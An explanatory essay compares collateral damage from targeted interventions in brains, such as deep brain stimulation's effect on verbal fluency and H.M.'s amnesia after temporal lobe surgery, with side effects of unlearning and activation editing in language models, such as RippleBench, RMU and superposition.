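# Collateral Effects of Targeted Interventions on Shared Parts of Brains and Neural Networks

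## Shared parts, alternative parts and the kinds of collateral effect

A collateral effect is any change that an intervention on a brain or neural network causes outside its target function. The target function is whatever the surgeon or engineer set out to alter, such as a symptom, a fact or a behaviour. Collateral effects occur in both brains and networks, partly because a brain region or a component of a trained network often contributes to more than one function, so changing it to alter one function can affect the others.

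The treatment of essential tremor is a clinical example. The disease makes patients shake, most noticeably in the hands. When drugs do not control it, surgeons can implant an electrode in the ventral intermediate nucleus of the thalamus, a relay for movement signals deep in the brain. Steady electrical pulses through the electrode (deep brain stimulation) reduce the tremor, but they can also reduce verbal fluency, the number of words a patient can produce in a limited time. In the usual test, described in *Deep brain stimulation effects on verbal fluency*, a patient might have one minute to name as many animals, or words with a given first letter, as possible. In *Verbal Fluency in Essential Tremor Patients*, Pedrosa, Auth and colleagues (2014) tested 17 patients at three settings of the stimulator. High-frequency pulses suppressed the tremor, but fluency was lower than with pulses at 10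 Hz, which did not help the tremor. With the stimulator off, fluency lay between the two and did not differ significantly from either, so the trial is better evidence that the frequency of the pulses affects fluency than that stimulation itself reduces it. In *Cognitive outcomes in patients with essential tremor treated with deep brain stimulation*, Al Ali, Lacy and colleagues (2024) reviewed 20 studies, in which fluency fell in some groups of patients and held steady in others, and marked cognitive decline was rare.

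Developers of language models meet the same problem in unlearning, which means trying to make a model forget something. They often target virology, because knowledge of how viruses spread and evolve could help someone build a weapon. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods, and all of them reduced the model's accuracy most on topics close to the removed one. They suggest, as an illustration and not a measured result, that a model that loses virology may also get worse at questions about allergies. Both subjects draw on antibodies and the immune response. When the researchers ranked Wikipedia articles by closeness to influenza B virus, immunoglobulin E, the class of antibody behind many allergic reactions, came somewhere between 250th and 500th, in the same band as herd immunity.

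Other tests found damage to harmless knowledge much closer to the target. They used RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes hazardous text. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, reported that after RMU a model scored below random guessing on the virology questions in a standard general-knowledge exam, which it was supposed to remain able to answer. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), a model treated with RMU failed to explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. Its answer scored 1, while the original model's answers to such questions scored 7 or more.

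### Reuse

Reuse means that one region or component contributes to several functions. The motor thalamus, which surgeons stimulate to reduce hand tremor, appears to be an example, because it is also active when patients speak. In *Dissociation between Simple and Complex Speech Motor Tasks*, Johari, Berger and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes in the motor thalamus of 13 patients who were awake during surgery. The patients held a vowel, repeated the syllable "ta", and said the sentence "Buy Bobby a puppy". Slow electrical activity rose more for the syllables and the sentence than for the vowel. Activity around 15 Hz dropped just before speech began, and dropped further before the sentence than before the vowel.

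However, a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, similarly warn that researchers can train a separate classifier to read information from an artificial network's internal states even if the network itself never uses that information. Only an intervention on the network can settle whether it does.

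### Weights, activations and directions

The shared part of an artificial network can be hard to identify because it may not be a single unit. The network consists of layers of simple units. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next, and after training they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the values the units take on a particular input. The list of one layer's activations is a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in the layer.

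Features are properties of the input, such as "this text is about viruses", and many of them correspond to directions in that space. The further an activation vector extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A later layer can detect the feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that direction. The result is called the readout.

Knowledge editing and most unlearning methods change weights, so their effects persist on every later input. Activation steering adds or removes a direction while the model runs, without changing the weights. Ablation switches off chosen units, so it is the closest of these methods to a surgical lesion.

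A polysemantic component is a unit that responds to several unrelated features. If a unit is active on both recipes and tax law, an engineer who switches it off to remove the recipes will also damage the network's handling of tax law. Millière and Buckner attribute such units to the way networks store concepts, as overlapping patterns spread over many units. In superposition, this goes further, and a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of two units, for instance, has only two directions at right angles, so if it represents three features, at least two of them will not be at right angles to each other. Superposition increases the network's capacity but causes interference, which means that altering one stored item changes another whose representation overlaps with it.

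### An illustration with two directions

This example uses invented numbers to show the size of the effect. Two features have directions u and v, each of length 1, at an angle of 60 degrees, so their dot product is cos(60°) = 0.5. An input that contains only the second feature, at strength 1, produces the activation vector v, and the readout of the second feature is v·v = 1.

Now an engineer removes the first feature by projecting it out, which means subtracting from every activation vector the part that lies along u. For v that part is 0.5u, so v becomes v − 0.5u. The readout of the second feature is then

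v·(v − 0.5u) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 − cos²(60°) = 0.75.

The second feature loses a quarter of its signal, although the input never contained the first feature. The readout stays at 1 at 90 degrees, where the cosine is zero, but falls to 0.25 at 30 degrees.

Large models have thousands of dimensions per layer, enough for a great many directions to be almost perpendicular. Removing one direction at 85 degrees to the harmless feature causes a loss of under 1 percent. But a topic is unlikely to occupy just one direction. Removing ten directions, perpendicular to one another and each at 85 degrees to the harmless feature, makes the loss ten times as large, about 7.6 percent. Iterative nullspace projection, which Millière and Buckner describe, removes several directions in turn. Researchers train a classifier to detect a concept in the activations, project out the direction that the classifier relies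 on, and repeat with a new classifier trained on what remains.

The loss also depends on how later layers read the feature. A layer that read only the part of v perpendicular to u would be unaffected. A network that can keep learning could therefore repair the damage by shifting its readout towards the part that survived.

Measurements from unlearning broadly agree with this picture. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compared examples that a model should retain with the forget set, the data it should lose. The closer a retained example was to the forget set in the model's representation space, the more the model's answer to it deteriorated after unlearning, as scored by word overlap with the original model's answer. Unlearning by further training is messier than projecting out a direction, so the result supports the link between overlap and damage without confirming the formula.

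### Degeneracy and redundancy

Because functions can overlap in the parts they use, an intervention aimed at one function can also affect others. It can also have less effect on its target than intended, because other parts may be able to perform the same function. This is called redundancy if those parts are copies of one another, and degeneracy if they differ in structure.

A single neuron can show both redundancy and degeneracy. If it has four equally strong inputs, each sufficient on its own to make it fire, the inputs are redundant, because when one is cut, any of the other three can do exactly what it did. If the inputs are instead weak and unequal, so that only certain combinations make the neuron fire, those combinations are degenerate, because they are different means to the same result. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, take this example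 from an earlier review and object that the two cases differ only in the strength of the connections, so anyone who counted just the cell bodies as structure would call both redundant. They prefer to define the two terms by effects on an output. The structural definition is more convenient for lesions and ablations, where a researcher has removed a particular part and wants to know what else could do its work. Even there, though, whether something counts as redundant or degenerate depends on how finely one describes the system.

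Their best case for distinguishing the terms comes from the gastric mill, the grinding apparatus in a crab's stomach. Two of its circuits produce equivalent output under normal conditions. One disturbance makes them behave differently, while another leaves them indistinguishable. Exact copies could not respond differently to the same disturbance. This makes a function harder to abolish, because an intervention that stops one circuit may leave the other running, and a test under a single condition cannot show whether the surviving parts are copies.

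### Four routes to a collateral effect

The drop in verbal fluency under thalamic stimulation could come about in at least four ways, and each has a counterpart in language models.

The intervention may reach neighbouring parts. Ehlen, Schoenecker and colleagues (2014), in *Differential effects of deep brain stimulation on verbal fluency*, found a marked decline in fluency in 13 patients when the stimulator was on. They attributed it to current spreading into nuclei further forward and nearer the midline, which they inferred from the electrodes' positions. A later experiment, *Thalamic deep brain stimulation decelerates automatic lexical activation* (2017), also linked the loss to electrodes placed further forward. If this explanation is right, more precise targeting should preserve patients' verbal fluency. Unlearning can also affect more than its target. Rinberg and colleagues note that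 gradient-based unlearning may suppress two unrelated concepts together merely because they often appear together in the training text.

Alternatively, the part itself may be shared, in which case better aim does not help. If the same thalamic cells serve both the hand and speech, which the recordings by Johari and colleagues do not rule out, even a perfectly placed electrode will disturb both. Knowledge in a model can be shared in the same way. Rinberg and colleagues cite earlier work on how a model can rebuild a removed capability from fragments of harmless knowledge. Preventing this would mean removing those fragments too, along with whatever else depends on them.

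Parts downstream of the target may lose an input they depend on. The motor thalamus receives signals from the cerebellum and the basal ganglia and influences the motor areas of the cortex. Damage to the thalamus can halt speech or make a patient repeat words, and Johari and colleagues suggest that the cause may be disrupted projections to speech areas in the cortex. Al Ali and colleagues mention a similar proposal that longer stimulation pulses impair verbal memory by disrupting projections to the frontal lobe. If so, the cortex would fail despite being intact. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer reads from a running record of the text and writes its results back into it. A change in an early layer therefore alters what all the later layers receive, so a later layer may stop working even though nothing is wrong with the layer itself.

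Finally, the rest of the system adapts. Al Ali and colleagues describe a study of 17 patients whose fluency fell three days after surgery, before anyone had switched the stimulator on, which points to the operation itself as the cause. A year later the loss was no longer detectable in the group, although four patients who had lost half their fluency at first were still 38 percent down. Other parts may have compensated by taking over the work, or the tissue may have recovered from the operation; the fluency scores can't distinguish between the two. Compensation usually shows up as recovery, but it could also cause harm if a part that takes on new work does its old work less well. A language model with fixed weights can't learn to compensate for damage, but its later layers still respond to the altered input, and further training lets the weights change as well.

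### Two difficulties for removal

If functions reuse the same parts, trying to remove one should damage the others, and the damage should be greater the more they share with the target. Degeneracy should make the removal incomplete, because the function should survive the loss of any one part that performs it, or come back once other parts take over. Early experiments with artificial networks hinted at this resilience. Millière and Buckner recount that when researchers disabled units at random, performance tended to decline gradually instead of collapsing.

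The two difficulties make each other worse. An engineer who finds that a capability has survived can also remove the alternative parts, but those parts may have other functions, and removing each one can eliminate some harmless ability. The extent of the damage depends on how much the parts overlap and how many alternatives there are. Both may differ between a thalamus and a language model, or between two models trained on different data.

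## Deep brain stimulation: how one electrode changes several functions

The thalamus is one target for deep brain stimulation. In Parkinson's disease, which causes slow movement, stiffness and tremor, surgeons more often stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, a lens-shaped structure just below the thalamus. They usually operate when drugs no longer control the symptoms. They can also destroy a small piece of brain tissue instead of implanting an electrode.

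Deep brain stimulation has a large intended effect on movement in Parkinson's disease. Starr, Mogilner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Year Outcomes From Deep Brain Stimulation*, followed patients from the randomised trial INTREPID. According to HealthDay's *Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Effective Long Term for Parkinson Disease* (2025), their average motor score without medication (higher is worse) fell from 42.8 to 21.1 in the first year. After five years it was 27.6, about a third below the starting point, though only 137 of the 191 participants completed the follow-up.

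### What the pulses reach

Surgeons usually implant one lead on each side of the brain and connect both to a pulse generator under the skin of the chest. A typical lead is a thin wire with four metal contacts near its tip. After the operation a clinician chooses which contact to use and sets the strength, duration and frequency of the pulses. *Reduced Verbal Fluency following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* (Houvenaghel, Le Jeune and colleagues, 2015) gives typical settings of about 2 volts, 60 millionths of a second per pulse and 130 pulses a second.

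Each pulse briefly changes the voltage around nearby cells. Axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals, generally respond to weaker pulses than cell bodies do. An impulse that starts partway along an axon travels in both directions, forward to the cells the axon contacts and back to its own cell body. The current can therefore affect distant regions, including some whose fibres only pass by the electrode. Near the electrode, a cell body may fire less than before while its own axon follows the pulses. This is why stimulating a nucleus can relieve the same symptoms as destroying it, even though stimulation sends signals out of the nucleus.

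The volume of tissue activated is an estimate of how far this effect extends. Researchers locate the contact on a brain scan, calculate the electric field around it, and draw a boundary where the field drops below the strength needed to make axons fire. A common threshold is 0.2 volts per millimetre. In the simplest model the contact is a point in uniform tissue, and the field at distance r is

E = I / (4πσr²),

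where I is the current and σ is the tissue's conductivity. With a current of 3 milliamps and a conductivity of 0.2 siemens per metre, the field falls to the threshold at about 2.4 mm. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 61 cubic millimetres. The whole subthalamic nucleus is only around 150 cubic millimetres, so the sphere is about two-fifths of its size.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Halving the conductivity nearly triples the volume, to about 170 cubic millimetres, which is more than the entire nucleus. Real tissue also isn't uniform, and an axon's response depends on its orientation in the field. Whatever values are assumed, the volume in this model grows with the current to the power of 1.5, so doubling the current multiplies the volume by 2.8. Current therefore acts as a dose, like steering strength in a language model.

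The nucleus has three territories, which receive input from different areas of the cortex. *Deep brain stimulation effects on verbal fluency dissociated by target* (John, Wylie and colleagues, 2021) describes a motor territory towards the top and outer side, an associative territory in the centre and a limbic territory towards the midline. The associative territory contributes to attention and planning, and the limbic one to emotion and motivation. Clinicians aim for the motor territory, but a sphere of stimulation almost 5 mm across can easily extend beyond it.

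### How much patients lose

*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Subthalamic Nucleus on Neurocognitive Function* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) pooled six studies that compared 117 patients with electrodes in both subthalamic nuclei against 121 who took medication alone. Because the studies used different tests, the researchers converted each result into a standardised effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A value of −0.5 means the operated patients did half a standard deviation worse. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

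The last column of the table converts the effect size into the share of medicated patients who did better than the average patient who had surgery. This conversion assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

| Ability | Effect size | 95% confidence interval | Medicated patients above the average operated patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal fluency, overall | −0.553 | −0.798 to −0.309 | 71% |
| Phonemic fluency (words with a given first letter) | −0.842 | −1.135 to −0.550 | 80% |
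| Semantic fluency (words in a category) | −0.405 | −0.757 to −0.053 | 66% |
| Learning and memory | −0.305 | −0.595 to −0.014 | 62% |
| Executive functions | −0.025 | −0.434 to 0.384 | 51% |

The loss of fluency is the best supported of these results. The interval for memory barely excludes zero, and Wang and colleagues call the result non-significant in their conclusion, although their analysis gives a p-value of 0.040. For executive functions, such as planning and switching between tasks, the average effect is close to zero, but the interval is wide and results varied between studies, so a modest loss is still possible.

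Only one of the six studies assigned patients at random. In two of the others, the medicated patients had been ill for less time and had two or three more years of education, both of which could have helped their fluency. The true effect of surgery may therefore be closer to zero than −0.842.

In a more recent study, *Declining verbal fluency after DBS in Parkinson's disease*, Pennings, Verwijk and colleagues (2026) tested 94 patients before surgery and about six months after it. The average number of words patients produced across three letters fell from 38.4 to 36.1, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The study had no unoperated comparison group, so practice may have hidden part of the loss, although the researchers used different letters the second time.

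Patients also varied widely around this average. In the same study, 24 percent got reliably worse and 12 percent got reliably better, while about 5 percent would be expected in each group by chance. Those who got worse had higher scores before surgery, 44 words compared with 34 for those who improved, so some of them may have been tested on an unusually good day.

### Is the current or the operation to blame?

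As in essential tremor, the cause could be the current or the injury from inserting the electrode. To separate the two, *Neuropsychological outcomes from constant current deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Tröster, Jankovic and colleagues, 2016) compared 101 patients randomly assigned to begin stimulation a week after receiving their electrodes with 35 assigned to wait three months.

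By the three-month test, fluency had fallen in both groups. Category fluency was down by 1.9 points in the stimulated patients and 1.4 in those still waiting for stimulation. Letter fluency was down by 1.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. On a harder test, which required patients to alternate between categories, the waiting group lost more than the stimulated group, 1.9 points against 1.2. Much of the loss therefore occurs without stimulation.

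Tröster and colleagues think the current probably adds to the damage, because letter fluency fell significantly only in the stimulated group. But that group was nearly three times as large, so the same drop would reach significance more easily there. They doubt that group size explains the result, though the direct comparison between the groups showed no significant difference. A 2026 review, *Basal ganglia neurophysiological markers of non-motor symptoms in Parkinson's disease*, also attributes the loss mainly to the small injury from surgery.

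Another way to test the current's effect is to turn it off. In *Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation Does Not Have Any Acute Effects on Verbal Fluency* (Atkinson-Clement, Leimbach and Jahanshahi, 2019), 31 patients completed the same kinds of fluency test with the stimulator on and after half an hour with it off. Switching it off made their movement much worse, raising the average motor score from 11.7 to 29.8, but made no significant difference to how many words they produced or how quickly. The current was clearly acting on its target function, so a large immediate effect on fluency should have been visible. An effect that was slower to fade could still have outlasted the half-hour break.

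Some experiments suggest that the current itself impairs fluency. Wang and colleagues describe one in which 12 patients' fluency was worse at more than 130 pulses a second than with no stimulation. Fluency tended to be better at 10 pulses a second, but the difference was not statistically significant. Atkinson-Clement and colleagues count more studies that found no immediate effect of stimulation than studies that found harm, and conclude that surgery and stimulation may both contribute. This conclusion fits the evidence, but the contribution from surgery is easier to demonstrate.

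### Does the position of the contact matter?

If fluency declines because current spreads into a part of the nucleus that supports speech, the loss should depend on which contact delivers the current. John and colleagues tested this in 23 patients with subthalamic electrodes. Patients with higher contacts on the left side lost more fluency, and the height of the left contact accounted for 24 percent of the variation between patients. The other two coordinates on the left and all three on the right did not predict the loss. With six coordinates and so few patients, one such link could easily arise by chance.

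Earlier studies that John and colleagues summarise disagree about where stimulation reduces fluency. In one, fluency fell when the current covered more of the lower part of the subthalamic nucleus, which is the opposite result. In another, it fell whichever contact was active. A third linked contacts further forward on the left to better fluency. John and colleagues also found a similar decline in 17 patients with electrodes in the internal globus pallidus, so the loss isn't specific to the subthalamic nucleus.

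The damage might instead lie along the electrode's path. Connectivity mapping can test this by comparing an electrode's position with a map of the brain's fibre tracts. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 48 patients that traced each electrode's route past tracts to the frontal lobe and thalamus. The study did not link the loss of fluency to damage in any particular tract. The loss may depend on damage to several tracts at once, or the maps may be too coarse to show a link.

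The newest evidence on position comes from stimulation at theta frequency, about 4 to 10 pulses a second. In *Antero‐Lateral Subthalamic Nucleus Theta Stimulation Improves Verbal Fluency in Parkinson's Disease*, Schoenwald, Bahners and colleagues (2025) tested 20 patients with the stimulator off and with 6 pulses a second on the left side, sent in each of three directions and in all directions at once. Neither the patients nor the testers knew which setting was active. Verbal fluency was better with each patient's best direction than with the stimulator off or with current sent in all directions.

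Schoenwald and colleagues chose the best direction after seeing the scores, though, which inflates the benefit, a problem they acknowledge. Even if direction made no difference, the highest of three noisy scores would on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above their common mean. All-round stimulation, which involved no selection, did not differ significantly from no stimulation. The researchers' map suggested that fluency improved most near the border between the motor and associative territories, but the cluster of good sites was not statistically significant (p = 0.311).

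### Medication and slowing

Evidence suggests that reduced medication does not cause the decline in fluency after surgery. Patients usually take less medication after the operation, and the loss of dopamine could in principle impair fluency. But Houvenaghel and colleagues found that the daily dose had fallen by 517 mg in ten patients whose letter fluency had declined and by 511 mg in 16 whose fluency had not. Tröster and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between the reduction in medication and the change in fluency.

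General slowing could also explain poor fluency, because a slower patient will produce fewer words in a minute even if vocabulary and planning are intact. In *Intact Lexicon Running Slowly*, Ehlen, Krugel and colleagues (2013) supported this explanation by finding longer response times in stimulated patients with poor fluency. It remains unclear whether the current or the operation caused the slowing.

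Foley, Foltynie and colleagues (2017), in *Apathy and Reduced Speed of Processing Underlie Decline in Verbal Fluency*, studied 28 patients treated with deep brain stimulation. Those who slowed down more on a timed symbol-matching test also lost more category fluency. Greater loss was also associated with worse executive functions, but not after the researchers controlled for speed. Patients who were more apathetic before surgery also lost more fluency, and speed did not account for this.

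Houvenaghel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion because patients with declining fluency showed greater slowing or apathy but no clear loss of executive functions. But their way of dividing the patients was weak. They counted a patient as declining if the change was at least half a standard deviation worse than the average change in unoperated patients. About 31 percent of patients would meet that criterion by chance, and in the study 38 percent met it for letter fluency and 31 percent for category fluency. The declining groups must have included many patients whom surgery had not affected, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect.

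Pennings and colleagues used a much stricter criterion and a larger sample, and their results are evidence against a general slowing of thought. They used the Stroop test, in which patients read colour words, name patches of colour, and then name the ink colour of words that spell a different colour. After surgery, the time patients took to read the words rose from 45 to 49 seconds, and the time to name the patches rose from 61 to 69 seconds. But patients took no longer to join numbered circles with a pencil, another common test of mental speed.

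The Stroop test requires spoken answers and the pencil test with circles doesn't, so the patients may have been speaking more slowly rather than thinking more slowly. Better hand movement after surgery could also have hidden slower thinking in the pencil test. Slowing may be part of the explanation for the fluency loss, but changes in either of the first two Stroop parts explained only 3 or 4 percent of the variation in that loss, and one of the two correlations depended on a single outlying patient.

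### Conflict, mood and memory

According to one influential theory, the subthalamic nucleus helps people hold back a response while they weigh competing options. If so, stimulation might make patients choose too hastily. The last part of the Stroop test creates such a conflict because patients must suppress the habit of reading the word. Hasty patients should answer faster and make more mistakes.

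The Stroop studies don't show that pattern. Pennings and colleagues found that patients took 130 seconds to finish the last part of the test after surgery, up from 105 before. Tröster and colleagues found that scores on the same part fell by 2.9 points in stimulated patients and 2.4 in those still waiting for stimulation. When Atkinson-Clement and colleagues turned the stimulator off, neither the delay caused by conflicting words nor the number of errors changed significantly. But a Stroop conflict has one correct answer, so these results are weak evidence about how patients choose between two tempting options, where haste could do more harm in daily life.

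The current affects mood more clearly, and on average improves it. In the trial by Tröster and colleagues, depression scores fell by 8.7 points in the stimulated group and by 3.1 in the group waiting for stimulation. This difference was significant, unlike the fluency results. It may not come from stimulating the limbic territory, since patients could feel better because they can move more easily. In the 31 patients studied by Atkinson-Clement and colleagues, depression scores barely changed after half an hour without current, which also suggests that the effect is indirect or slow.

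There is some evidence that stimulation at the lower contacts affects mood directly. *Basal ganglia neurophysiological markers of non-motor symptoms in Parkinson's disease* cites several studies in which stimulation in the limbic part of the nucleus caused hypomania, a state of abnormally raised mood and energy. The same electrode can therefore improve or disturb mood, depending on which contact is used.

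Memory is harder to assess. Wang and colleagues found a small memory loss in stimulated patients compared with medicated patients, and suggest that stimulation may disrupt circuits linking the basal ganglia, thalamus and cortex. But Tröster and colleagues found that their patients recalled stories and pictures slightly better a year after surgery than before it, and no individual's score changed by more than one standard deviation. Familiarity with the tests could explain the improvement. Neither result shows that stimulating a particular territory impairs memory.

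### How far can clinicians reduce the side effects?

Switching stimulation to a different contact on the electrode is the simplest adjustment because it needs no further surgery, though it cannot repair damage from the operation. John and colleagues estimated that fluency was 0.4 points better for each millimetre lower the left contact lay. Their patients had lost 2.2 points on average across both targets, so recovering that much would take a shift of 5.5 mm. That would take most contacts out of the nucleus, which is only a few millimetres thick. Even a smaller shift down could cause problems, since the best sites for treating movement symptoms tend to be near the top and outer side, and the lower contacts carry the risk of hypomania.

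Lowering the frequency involves a similar compromise. Schoenwald and colleagues didn't record motor scores, so their trial can't show whether patients could tolerate theta stimulation all day. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports that when patients who sometimes freeze while walking received 60 pulses a second, their freezing improved, but their overall motor scores were no better than with the stimulator off and worse than at 140 pulses a second.

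Adaptive stimulation varies the strength of the current according to the patient's state. The lead records electrical activity near the contact. The device usually tracks beta waves, which rise and fall 13 to 30 times a second and tend to be stronger when movement is slow and stiff. A single-threshold system changes the current quickly when beta activity crosses a set level, while a dual-threshold system adjusts it over several minutes to keep beta activity within a range.

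The largest home trial so far is ADAPT-PD, which enrolled 68 people who already had conventional stimulation. Its main report, *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), describes it as open-label, meaning patients knew which treatment they were receiving. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) review the results in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*. The main test was whether patients kept roughly the same daily hours of good movement without troublesome involuntary movements. This was true of 91 percent of patients with dual thresholds and 79 percent with a single threshold.

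In the long-term phase, 45 percent of patients reported fewer side effects, although average quality of life did not change. These patients knew they were receiving the new treatment, so expectation may account for part of the improvement. The same caution applies to *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a 2025 study in which eight patients reported better overall well-being at home and six chose to stay on the adaptive setting.

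The reduction in current was also modest. Adaptive stimulation used 11 to 13 percent less electrical energy than continuous stimulation. Because energy rises with the square of the current, a steady reduction would mean about 6 percent less current. In the point-source model, this would shrink the volume of tissue activated by only about 9 percent. The benefit could be greater if the current dropped sharply when it caused the most side effects, but today's devices aren't designed to detect those times. Beta activity has only a weak and inconsistent relationship with mood and cognition, and Koeglsperger and colleagues regard adaptive control of non-motor symptoms as still exploratory.

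## Surgical removal of brain tissue: what is lost along with the target

Surgeons can also treat a brain disorder by removing or destroying the tissue that causes it. The best-known collateral effect of such an operation is the amnesia of Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008. *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reports that his severe epilepsy caused more than 50 major convulsions a year despite nearly toxic doses of medication. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, which lie beneath the temples, including much of the hippocampus and most of the amygdala, a nearby structure involved in emotion.

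The operation largely achieved its aim. Over the next 14 years, Molaison had a major convulsion only once every two or three years, on lower doses of medication. But he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes an examination in April 1955 at which he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He had just been talking to another doctor but denied that anyone had spoken to him. His IQ was 112, up from 104 before surgery, but he scored 67 on a memory scale that also averages about 100. He had also lost some memories from the three years before the operation.

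Other kinds of memory survived. According to *The Nature of Amnesia*, he could hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, and over three days he got better at tracing a shape seen in a mirror, although he did not remember trying it. Milner and colleagues found that he recognised faces in fragmentary black-and-white pictures better than any of eight men his age. He could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow where he had lived for eight years, but after six months in a job he could not describe the work.

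### Which tissue mattered

Scoville had performed similar operations on patients with psychosis, and comparing their outcomes suggests that the severe amnesia requires damage to the hippocampal region on both sides. In one woman he removed the amygdala and the tissue around it on both sides but spared the hippocampus. Her memory score was 125, in line with her IQ of 122. Another woman lost the hippocampus on one side only. Her memory was poor for a few weeks, but 16 months later it was normal for her IQ.

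Scoville and Milner concluded that the memory loss depended on how much of the hippocampus the surgeon removed, but their cases fit this only loosely. In two patients, the removal extended 5.5 cm back from the tips of the temporal lobes. One of them believed he had arrived at the hospital the night before, though he had been there six weeks. The other knew she had spent the past week working in her hospital's beauty parlour.

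These distances were the surgeon's own estimates, and the one for Molaison was wrong. For *Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain based on histological sectioning* (2014), Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues cut his brain into 2,401 slices and photographed each one. The damage extended about 5.5 cm on the left and 4.4 cm on the right, less than the 8 cm Scoville had reported. Around 2 cubic centimetres of healthy-looking hippocampus remained on each side.

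Annese and colleagues found that Molaison's entorhinal cortex had only about 2 percent of its normal volume on the left and 6.5 percent on the right. Most signals from the rest of the cortex reach the hippocampus through this region. They think that losing this input contributed more to his amnesia than losing the front of the hippocampus did. If so, part of his hippocampus was intact but stopped working because it no longer received input. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* likewise notes that his amnesia was worse than that of patients with damage confined to the hippocampus.

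Annese and colleagues also found a small scar on the underside of the left frontal lobe. Scoville had reached the temporal lobes through two holes above the eyes, and he may have caused the scar when he lifted the frontal lobes out of the way.

### Temporal lobe surgery today

Surgeons now treat temporal lobe epilepsy by operating on one side of the brain. In the standard operation, anterior temporal lobectomy, they must remove a good deal of tissue to reach the hippocampus. *Standard anterior temporal lobectomy using a retractorless technique* describes how the surgeon cuts down through the outer surface of the temporal lobe, separates the fusiform gyrus on its underside, and removes white matter until a fluid-filled cavity opens and the hippocampus comes into view. In a "selective" operation, the surgeon spares most of the outer surface but still cuts a path through it.

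Laser ablation avoids most of this loss. The surgeon passes a thin probe through the back of the head and along the hippocampus. An optical fibre inside the probe heats the tissue while an MRI scanner tracks the temperature.

Stavrogianni, Poprelka and colleagues (2025) combined 34 studies of open surgery and laser ablation in *Neuropsychological outcomes comparing traditional surgical approaches and laser interstitial thermal therapy*. They give a seizure-freedom rate of about 70 percent after open surgery and cite earlier reviews that found modestly lower rates after laser ablation. In the laser studies they list, the rate ranged from about a third to 81 percent.

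The table gives the share of patients whose test scores got worse, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Patients name pictures in naming tests and recall words or stories in verbal memory tests. Most of the studies counted a change only if it exceeded what retesting alone would usually produce. Under the usual version of that rule, about 5 percent of patients would appear to get worse by chance.

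| Ability and side of surgery | Worse after open surgery | Worse after laser ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming, left | 43% (27–61%), 351 patients | 9% (3–22%), 68 patients |
| Naming, right | 5% (0–52%), 183 patients | 8% (2–28%), 39 patients |
| Verbal memory, left | 36% (28–45%), 856 patients | 29% (9–62%), 96 patients |
| Verbal memory, right | 14% (10–20%), 808 patients | 3% (0–49%), 81 patients |
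| Visual memory, left | 16% (10–27%), 454 patients | 15% (2–62%), 41 patients |
| Visual memory, right | 16% (8–29%), 410 patients | 19% (3–61%), 26 patients |

The side of the surgery matters for verbal abilities because language depends mainly on the left hemisphere in most people. Visual memory declined equally often here after open surgery on either side, although textbooks often assign it to the right hemisphere.

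Collateral effects can also be beneficial. After right-sided surgery, 27 percent of patients got better at naming with each method, although the interval for open surgery runs from 5 to 71 percent. Stavrogianni and colleagues suggest that ending the seizures helps the intact left hemisphere work better. Milner and colleagues similarly attributed Molaison's higher IQ after surgery to fewer minor attacks, which had sometimes occurred 12 times in a two-hour test.

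### Damage on the way and damage at the target

Both methods destroy the hippocampus and amygdala, so the difference in their rates of harm is a rough estimate of how much harm comes from the other tissue that open surgery removes. After surgery on the left side, naming declined in 43 percent of patients who had open surgery and 9 percent of those treated with the other method. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the extra tissue would account for about four-fifths of the cases after open surgery, and the remaining 9 percent is not far above the rate expected by chance.

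Studies that map the removed tissue support the same conclusion. *Resection of dominant fusiform gyrus is associated with decline of naming function* compared the areas surgeons had removed with changes in patients' naming. In patients whose epilepsy had begun after the age of five, naming got worse after removals from the fusiform gyrus and, to a lesser degree, the neighbouring inferior temporal gyrus. Surgeons may remove both areas to reach the hippocampus, while the laser probe bypasses them.

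A weaker treatment might also protect naming simply by leaving more tissue, including the tissue that causes seizures. Across 14 studies, Stavrogianni and colleagues found that naming loss tended to be more common where more patients became seizure-free, though the link was borderline (p = 0.051). After they adjusted for seizure freedom, the odds of a naming decline with the laser were still about a quarter of those with open surgery.

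The verbal memory results are harder to interpret. The pooled rates of decline for left-sided patients, 36 and 29 percent, did not differ significantly, which would suggest that most of the loss comes from destroying the hippocampus itself. But the laser figure depends heavily on a small study by Greenway and colleagues in which all nine left-sided patients got worse. A simple count across the eight laser studies gives 26 declines among 96 patients, or 27 percent, and leaving out those nine patients lowers it to 17 of 87, or 20 percent.

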